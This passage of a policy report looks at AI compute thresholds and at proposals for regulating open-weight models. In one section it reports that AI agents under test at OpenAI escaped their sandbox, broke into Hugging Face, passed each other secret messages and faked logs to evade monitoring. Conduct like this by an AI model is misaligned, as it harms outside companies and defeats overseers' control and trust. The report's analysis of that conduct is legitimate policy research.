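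She argues that better data, fine-tuning, distillation and tools can make a model much more capable while adding little or nothing to its training compute, and that legislators can't use scaling laws to predict at how many FLOP a dangerous ability will appear. She also finds no good justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other figure, and adds that a small model in a sensitive use may be riskier than a large one in a harmless use.

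Hooker supports the first part with cases in which small new models beat large older ones. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon with 180 billion, released the year before. This example is weaker than the parameter counts suggest, because thresholds count compute. Meta trained its small model on much more text, so it took roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute despite having 1/22 of the parameters. Data from 2025 give her stronger support. R1 scored about as well as GPT-4.5, released around the same time, with less than a hundredth of the compute.

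Defenders of thresholds, including Epoch AI and Heim and Koessler, need them to work only as a first filter. They argue that new abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Efficiency gains also help the companies with the most chips, which can apply a better method at a larger scale. When a smaller model catches up a year later, regulators already know what it may be able to do.

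The reply describes companies better than individual models. In early 2025 the models with the most training compute were not the most capable. OpenAI's o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, scored five points higher, mainly because of reasoning training. But o1 also came from one of the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI explains that such companies have an advantage even in efficiency, because most of their compute goes into experiments and testing whether a new method works at large scale often takes a lot of compute. In Europe these experiments don't count toward a model's compute total, so a company can reach an ability first because of its overall compute and still release a model below the threshold.

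Hooker is right that a model's total training compute is a poor guide to how capable it is compared with another company's model. Defenders of compute thresholds can still argue that large totals are a useful sign of which companies to watch. But Hooker's point weakens their case where open-weight models are concerned, because Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both close to the leading models in capability and, on Epoch AI's figures, below every threshold that brings safety duties.

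### What comparisons between models leave open

A correlation between training compute and capability across released models does not show how much compute contributes to capability. Companies that buy the most chips also tend to hire the best researchers and pay for better data, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from the researchers and data. Distillation makes compute look less important than it was, because a student model's compute total leaves out its teacher's training.

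The compute estimates may not be independent of capability. Epoch AI mentions in its notes on GLM-4 that the model came close to the best models of its time. If an analyst infers from good scores that a model must be large, some of the correlation between compute and scores results from how the compute was estimated.

The index also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, because a general score doesn't show whether a model can help to make a weapon or break into a network, let alone what someone could train it to do after release. Comparing models also can't establish whether any of them is dangerous. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months, but in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The model did this for six releases, at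 roughly $1,000 each.

To test the thresholds directly, researchers would need data on models above and below each one, with training compute counted the same way for every model and dangerous abilities tested before and after fine-tuning. Developers of closed models rarely publish their compute totals, and most public tests cover models that have already been released.

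## Incidents and disputes that tested the thresholds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company behind the public model repository. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Their decision gives little reason to doubt compute thresholds, because the agents ran on a leading developer's own closed models and officials based their explanation on the kind of incident, without mentioning FLOP.

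### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, the company switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access.

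The agents then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents used two flaws in the software that processes datasets. One exposed passwords and other secrets, and the other let the agents run their own code on Hugging Face's machines. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar test.

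Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In August, it said the unreleased model was mainly responsible. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

This was confirmed harm to an outside company, although nobody was injured and the known damage was small.

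### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report "any critical safety incident pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 15 days. The duty therefore applies only if the event involves a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

Companies send these reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Both statements concern the type of incident and do not mention training compute.

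The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires no injury, but an incident must meet three conditions at once. The paper recommends that companies also report model theft and loss of control when nobody has been hurt.

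| Condition | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed their restrictions, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | They may have been using every available means to finish the task, and deception is hard to define |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox | The breach began during an evaluation |
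| The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents attacked a real company without instructions to do so | The damage was far below the level that the law treats as catastrophic |

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet.

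When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR published its account of the faked logs at the end of August, more than two weeks after Snow gave the state's view. This evidence of deception strengthens the argument on the first condition but has little bearing on the third.

Compute could have been a second reason, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI does not publish the training compute of its models. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that analysts thought only a few models exceeded SB 53's compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, while Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 was below it. If both models in the breach had used less than 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a fatal incident.

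At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said no frontier company had met SB 53's "thresholds" when the bill passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant the FLOP threshold, her claim conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

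New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so a similar breach after their laws take effect in January 2027 would raise the same doubts.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement. None of the incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local also reports that autonomous agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May.

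The compute threshold may matter more for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because McCandlish's statement suggests that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. California could widen its definition of an incident and still receive no mandatory reports about those models. Legislators would have to change both the definition and the rule on which models count to close the two gaps.

### What California proposed in November

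After the breach, Governor Newsom asked a panel of four experts how the state should update its safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency published the panel's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. Its recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

Several of the report's recommendations address what SB 53 missed in July. The report recommends that companies report more kinds of safety incidents, and do so within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Independent bodies would test models during training and development as well as at deployment. This testing would cover models like the unreleased one in the breach, which OpenAI had been using only internally.

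Accounts differ on which developers the new rules would cover. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, says the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies", which would include a start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, says the standards would apply to major developers of advanced models. In that case the state would still need a way to decide who is a major developer, and compute is an obvious candidate. The recommendations listed by the governor's office contain no FLOP figure, so they neither keep nor replace the 10^26 threshold.

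The recommendations do give compute another role, by requiring developers to disclose how much of it they use to automate AI development. This disclosure would measure an activity inside a company, and it could draw attention to a laboratory even if each of its models stayed below a training threshold.

The report also recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court after it took effect. This power suits a closed model, because the developer can stop every copy it runs, but like a European recall, it would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

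### Would the vetoed bill have covered the breach?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that it would also have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control.

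Wiener may be right, but his claim depends on the same unpublished figure, because his bill also had a compute threshold. If the models involved in the breach were above that threshold, the two laws impose different duties on the same kind of developer.

The breach gives little support to Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047, which was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The attack came from one of the largest developers. A threshold designed to pick out such companies therefore targeted the right ones, but the law's duties were too weak to require a report.

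OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 a month after the company learned of the breach, Fortune (2026) reports. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 and does not regret it, wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the incident. His idea would base regulation on the training method, so it could apply to models above or below a FLOP threshold.

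### A lawsuit that does not depend on compute

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach and related incidents. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These claims concern how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, and the state does not have to show that any model exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

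According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean the agents carried out 80 successful attacks. The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

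No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The state is also seeking an injunction, which could matter much more because it might force OpenAI to change how it runs its tests.

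General law of this kind could also apply to someone who uses an open-weight model to attack a company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The attacker's choice of model would make no difference. But such a law applies after an attack, and investigators must first find the attacker.

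### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's models are a clearer example of models that fall outside the rules because of their training compute. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that SB 53's threshold would not cover the company's latest models, although CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent carries them out. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse.

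Once the weights are public, determined criminals can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, so how easily a model can be jailbroken is little guide to what they could do with it. Hijacking endangers ordinary users, who may connect the model to their files and accounts without knowing that an attacker can redirect it.

Lowering the threshold alone would not have fixed either problem. Under a lower threshold, SB 53 would have required DeepSeek to publish information about its models and report serious incidents, but it sets no standard for how well a model must resist hijacking. CAISI found the weakness by testing the models, which it could do even though they were below the threshold.

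### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling American models to make Kimi K3. The accusation does not establish what was in the model's training data. Similar answers from two models would not establish this either, because their developers can train on the same public text, including model answers that users have posted online.

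Even if a company did secretly collect a rival's answers, doing so would add little to the compute counted toward the thresholds. Twenty million answers of 5,000 tokens each would total 100 billion tokens. Producing them with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take 2 × 100 billion × 100 billion = 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the European systemic-risk threshold. Neither the EU nor California would add the compute used to train the rival's model.

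A student model could stay below a compute threshold partly because its developer copied a teacher model that exceeds it. Lawmakers who want to deter unauthorised copying would have to address access to the teacher model, for example through contracts or checks on customer accounts. Developers that accuse competitors of copying can support their claims with records of suspicious requests. But they have a commercial interest in the outcome, so outsiders need to see the records before giving the claims much weight.

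Whether Kimi K3 is dangerous also doesn't depend on whether Moonshot copied anything. The model's attacks on simulated networks in the joint tests by CAISI and AISI would be just as concerning if Moonshot had trained it entirely on its own data. The two institutes ran those tests before Moonshot released the weights, which shows that a government can examine a strong open model before the public gets it, even if no compute threshold requires the examination.

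### Why misuse is hard to count

The tests of Kimi K3, and Epoch AI's experiments in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, demonstrated that an open-weight model can do a harmful task under certain conditions. Showing that criminals have used one requires evidence from a real attack, such as malicious software that contains the model or sends requests to it. Even then, the attacker might have succeeded with a closed model or without any model.

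Open weights make such evidence harder to collect. Hugging Face detected the July attack, and OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests. If the attackers had downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, the developer would have had no record of what they did. A low number of known cases could therefore mean either that misuse is rare or that victims seldom learn which model an attacker used.

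Reports about closed models are also incomplete because they depend on what companies choose to disclose. If the California complaint is correct, the public knew about only a third of the incidents that OpenAI had acknowledged to the state. Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had disclosed no similar escapes when KQED wrote in July, but that does not prove they had none. The company that discloses the most may also look the most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet.

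Mandatory reports to the state will fill only some of this gap. The public cannot obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and even legislators may receive versions with companies' trade secrets removed. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort and prioritise information about incidents.

The effect of a different rule is even harder to judge. A 48-hour deadline would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A lower compute threshold would not have changed the state's decision either, because its officials objected to the type of incident. Earlier intervention might have helped, since OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May and later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important.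 But the outside investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so their findings do not show whether an auditor would have caught the problem in time.

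## Proposals to repair the thresholds

Some proposals to repair compute thresholds would count more of the compute behind a model, and others would move the threshold. A few would use a different trigger, such as a model's test results or a company's spending. Three cases help to compare them:

- A company fine-tunes the public 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations on 100 million tokens, using 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.
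- A foreign laboratory trains a new model partly on answers from a closed American one. The training takes 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5.
- A person runs a downloaded model on their own machine without changing it.

Under the current thresholds, only the laboratory has duties, and those are the lighter European ones that apply if it offers the model in the EU.

### Counting more of the compute

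Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the thresholds and correct the compute totals that developers compare with them. Their proposals address the AI Act and the since-revoked American executive order. They recommend that the United States add fine-tuning compute to a model's original total once it exceeds 15% of the compute used in the original training run. This is just above the 14.4% at which they expect a measurable gain in general ability.

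A developer with a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could still add 1.3 × 10^25 without counting it, which would bring the actual total slightly above 10^26 while the legally counted total stayed below. The state laws passed since then are stricter because they count all of a developer's own later training. Neither approach affects the company in the first case, which would have to use more than 20,000 times as much compute to reach 15%.

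Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a model learns from another model. In effect, a regulator would multiply the student's total compute by as much as ten before comparing it with the threshold. The foreign laboratory's model would then count as up to 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European systemic-risk threshold but below the American ones. A multiplier also avoids giving R1's smallest and largest students almost the same total, as adding the teacher's compute would.

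But the regulator has to know that the student model had a teacher, and a laboratory that collected the teacher's answers without permission has a strong reason to deny it. The size of the correction is also uncertain. For model expansion, where a developer enlarges a small trained model, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for compute savings of 20% to 76%. An expanded model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 6.3 × 10^24 at the low end, which is below the European threshold, and 2.1 × 10^25 at the high end, which is above it. They ask for research that measures the savings directly.

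They also want regulators to consider inference compute, since it can replace some training compute. A regulator could do this for a company that sells answers produced with heavy inference, but not for the person in the third case, whose later use nobody can predict.

### Anthropic's lower threshold for large developers

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) is a set of recommendations written mainly for the US federal government. Its proposed duties would apply only to developers that build models needing more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

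These developers would test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. They could also report distillation attacks to a government agency and to one another, which might expose a laboratory like the one in the second case. That laboratory's model would still be below the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates also put DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and, narrowly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro below it.

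David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. In October, when a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, he warned on X that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he said the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

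Sacks is right about the compute figure taken alone. At the rental price from Heim and Koessler, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can raise. But the framework's second condition exempts a start-up until it earns $500 million or spends $1 billion a year. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the bill represents the framework's proposals. If the bill keeps both conditions, it would reach only start-ups that have already become large companies. The number of such companies could still grow, because the $500 million figure rises only with inflation. To address this, Anthropic's framework asks a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

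The comparison with 10^27 FLOP is harder to defend. If McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold near 10^27 would miss some of the strongest models available.

Sacks also objects to mandatory testing before release, whatever the threshold. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that favours him, quotes him calling one such plan "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to wait in line while China catches up. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission, and that product liability already gives them a strong reason to be careful.

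His suspicion of Anthropic's motives has some basis. The company already does part of what it wants the law to require, so new duties would cost it less than they would cost a competitor starting from nothing. But liability is a weak substitute when a model's weights are open, because the victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

### Ord's separate threshold for reasoning models

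Ord suggests that legislators might save compute thresholds by setting two. The higher one, 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, would apply to every model. The lower one, perhaps 10^24, would apply to models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference.

This would cover many of the open models that the existing thresholds miss. Epoch AI estimates that R1, Qwen3-235B Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 each took between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The foreign laboratory would also come under the rule if it trained its model to reason. But renting the chips for 10^24 FLOP costs only about $700,000, so Sacks's complaint about start-ups would apply more strongly here than to Anthropic's proposal. Exempting small companies would help them but could also exempt a small laboratory with a strong open model.

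Ord himself objects that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer bright lines. The s1 experiment illustrates the difficulty, because it showed that a user can add reasoning training for a few dollars. A developer could release a model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP without such training, stay outside the rule and leave its users to add it.

A legislator could close that gap by covering any model that somebody could cheaply teach to reason. Almost every capable language model probably fits that description by now, so the rule would become a plain threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match today's 10^25 FLOP models in about two years while staying below the threshold.

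### Testing what a model can do

Legislators have already tried to write a threshold that accounts for gains in efficiency. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. It would still have covered a model that reached the same performance with a tenth of the compute.

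But no known model had used that much compute by the end of 2024, so nobody could say how well such a model performed. The final version of the bill went back to a fixed amount of compute and added a minimum cost.

Anthropic's framework allows for a similar change later. It says that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense. The main difficulty, which Transformer raised in 2024, is still that somebody has to choose which models to test. Under a capability rule, a regulator also has nothing to act on before training starts.

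A developer that wants to avoid the duties could submit a version of its model that scores badly because it refuses dangerous questions. The law would therefore have to require evaluators to test the model without its refusals, and it would have to specify how much inference compute they may use.

These problems are a reason to use both compute and benchmarks as triggers. A regulator can use compute to identify which companies to contact before training, and a cheap set of benchmarks to find strong models that took less compute. The European Commission's power to designate models works somewhat like this.

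The law could require a company that fine-tunes public weights to test the modified model, but then thousands of harmless projects would need a new test. Without that requirement, the original developer would have to test what fine-tuning could do before it releases the weights.

### Rules that follow the company

Dean Ball, a policy writer, made the general case against compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for Hyperdimensional after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He argued that legislators cannot set a threshold that keeps exempting small companies as compute gets cheaper and also keeps covering models with the same abilities as training gets more efficient.

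Ball also raised a problem with enforcement. Some proposals would make data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough chips to train a large model. If developers learn to spread one training run over many sites, a customer could stay below the limit at each of them. Ball did not know how far this technique would develop. He thought it conceivable that developers could train a model across thousands of sites, but unlikely that millions of people would ever lend their personal devices. He accepted compute thresholds only as a temporary way to make sure that the few largest laboratories talked to the government.

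Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan based a proposal on that purpose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Legal duties would apply to a company because of a feature such as its spending on AI research and development, and they would cover its activities as a whole. A company could not escape them by distilling a model or keeping each training run small. The duties would also cover what a company does with unreleased models, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. According to Singer and colleagues, Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a rule would regulate.

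This rule would not cover a small group with a dangerous model, however capable the model was. Supporters can answer that the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first, which gives everyone else some warning. Open-weight models trail the leading models by three to seven months, so the warning may be short.

The best-known bill to use company size is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in July 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier House draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The new bill puts more weight on spending. Obernolte's office said in a press release that this lets smaller innovators build new technologies without unnecessary federal red tape.

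The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still has a compute threshold. To be covered, a company must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the company's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company's size then determines its duties.

| Class | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main additional duties |
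|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | assessment of its safety measures by a licensed outside body |

The revenue threshold is low enough to include a laboratory that spends heavily but sells little, which the state laws treat as a small developer. But the safety framework only has to cover the company's frontier models. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the framework could leave them out, even though the company easily meets the spending test. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the size of each model would not matter.

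The bill lets an official in the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. It requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Yet those advances allow smaller training runs to produce dangerous abilities, which would call for a lower threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that some supporters of open models, on an early reading of the bill, thought it would not end open-source AI but complained that the regulator could later move the thresholds. The regulator could only raise them, which would exempt more models.

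The FRONTIER Act also lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, a change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it causes no death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have qualified, provided that the model responsible had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

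None of this affects the three cases. Neither the company nor the person has trained a model with close to 10^26 FLOP, and the foreign laboratory's training compute is about a seventeenth of that.

### A treaty that also limits later training

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI more capable than humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP if the run further trains an existing model. The other thresholds trigger duties to test and report rather than a ban.

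The foreign laboratory's training run would be illegal under the treaty, as would the one that produced Apertus. Fine-tuning would remain legal in most cases. The company's run used about 1/2,400 of the compute allowed by the second limit, and DeepSeek used around 2 × 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune its 32-billion-parameter student. Even the reasoning training for R1, at between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been within that limit.

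To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. The draft treaty would require owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s would need about 73 days to perform 10^23 operations at full speed, or about seven months at one-third of full speed, the rate Apertus reached. An unregistered cluster therefore could not go far beyond the limit on later training unless it ran for a very long time. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, which would presumably include better methods for spreading a training run across many small sites.

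The treaty would not affect the person in the third case, because R1 can run on five H100s, well below the limit on clusters. The treaty aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence while letting people keep using existing models, so it would do little about someone who already has the weights of a model that is good at hacking.

The political objection is that the treaty needs the United States and China to lead it, and Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement. The draft assumes that the two governments do not trust each other, so it relies on tracking chips and inspecting their use. Inspectors would have to find hidden chips as well as check declared ones, which no government has tried on this scale.

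### Which proposals reach which actor

The table assumes that the company is too small to count as a large developer and that the foreign laboratory offers its model in the country or region concerned. A laboratory with no staff or property there could still ignore the law.

| Proposal | Company fine-tuning public weights | Foreign laboratory distilling a closed model | Person running a downloaded model |
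|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected totals (Pistillo and Villalobos) | no | in the EU, if the regulator learns of the teacher and uses a large enough multiplier | no |
| 10^25 FLOP for large developers (Anthropic) | no | no, though victims could report the distillation | no |
| 10^24 FLOP for reasoning models (Ord) | no | yes, if the model can reason | no |
| Capability tests | only if the law requires a new test after changes | yes, if the model is capable enough | no |
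| Company spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | no | only if the laboratory spends enough | no |
| FRONTIER Act | no | no, because its model is below 10^26 FLOP | no |
| MIRI's draft treaty | no, the run is below 10^23 FLOP | yes, the run is illegal | no |

The entries in the last column are all the same because every proposal regulates making or releasing a model. The proposals can affect the person in that column only beforehand, by changing which weights a developer publishes and what it tests before publishing them. Another bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down models they run for customers. Mowshowitz points out that it exempts open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

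### The debate in Washington in December 2026

No federal law with a training-compute threshold is in force. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The government has acted without such a law. In June 2026 it effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes this as a de facto licensing scheme. President Trump nevertheless opposes new rules and called fears about AI risk "a hoax" in September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

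Anthropic's draft bill has also met opposition from people who want stronger regulation. Mowshowitz collected their reactions in October in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that it would override state laws such as SB 53 and might make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" but said it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because Anthropic's bill gives the government much less power to write rules or order an emergency shutdown and does not require auditors to be licensed.

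Sacks's criticism is about which companies the law covers, while the others criticize what the government could do to those companies. A higher compute threshold might therefore satisfy him without meeting any of their demands.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" before blocking a model, to guard against abuse of the power. He said the standard should not be so strict that the government could never use the power when needed. He also said that the draft, unlike the June framework, requires companies to report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gains access to outside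 systems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay on 30 November. The National reports that he asked Congress for five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent auditors with the same access as an employee, a limit on how fast models can help improve their successors, and a way to pace the most advanced development. For the limit, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train later ones.

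The fifth would depend on capability. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, the government could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, a clear change from the October draft.

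For foreign laboratories, Amodei instead wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad and crack down on distillation. These measures would make it harder for a laboratory like the one in the second case to train its next model, whatever its compute total. They would not affect weights it has already published.

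## Measures for models that are already public

Publishing a model's weights is the last decision that affects every later use. Before that, the developer can delay the release, change the model or offer it only through its own service. Afterwards, everyone with a copy decides separately how to run it, how to fine-tune it and whom to give it to. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) start from this problem in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. In an article for Transformer, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they propose combining technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation by society.

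Preparation can help because an attacker still has to obtain a copy of the released model, find a machine to run it on and carry out an attack that works. The attacker may depend on others, such as the owners of a repository, a cloud company or a DNA manufacturer. Each of them can stop only some attacks, but most of their measures work regardless of how much compute went into training the model.

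### Before release

Tests that simulate hostile fine-tuning, like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, prevent harm only if a bad result would stop the release, so the developer should decide in advance which results would stop it.

Staged release gives the developer more chances to stop. It can first offer the model through its own service, then give the weights to selected researchers and security teams, and publish them only if neither stage reveals anything alarming. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Eleven days is enough for some tests, but not for repairing the software that the model might help to attack.

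Sharing weights with a selected group also works only if every recipient keeps them secret. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

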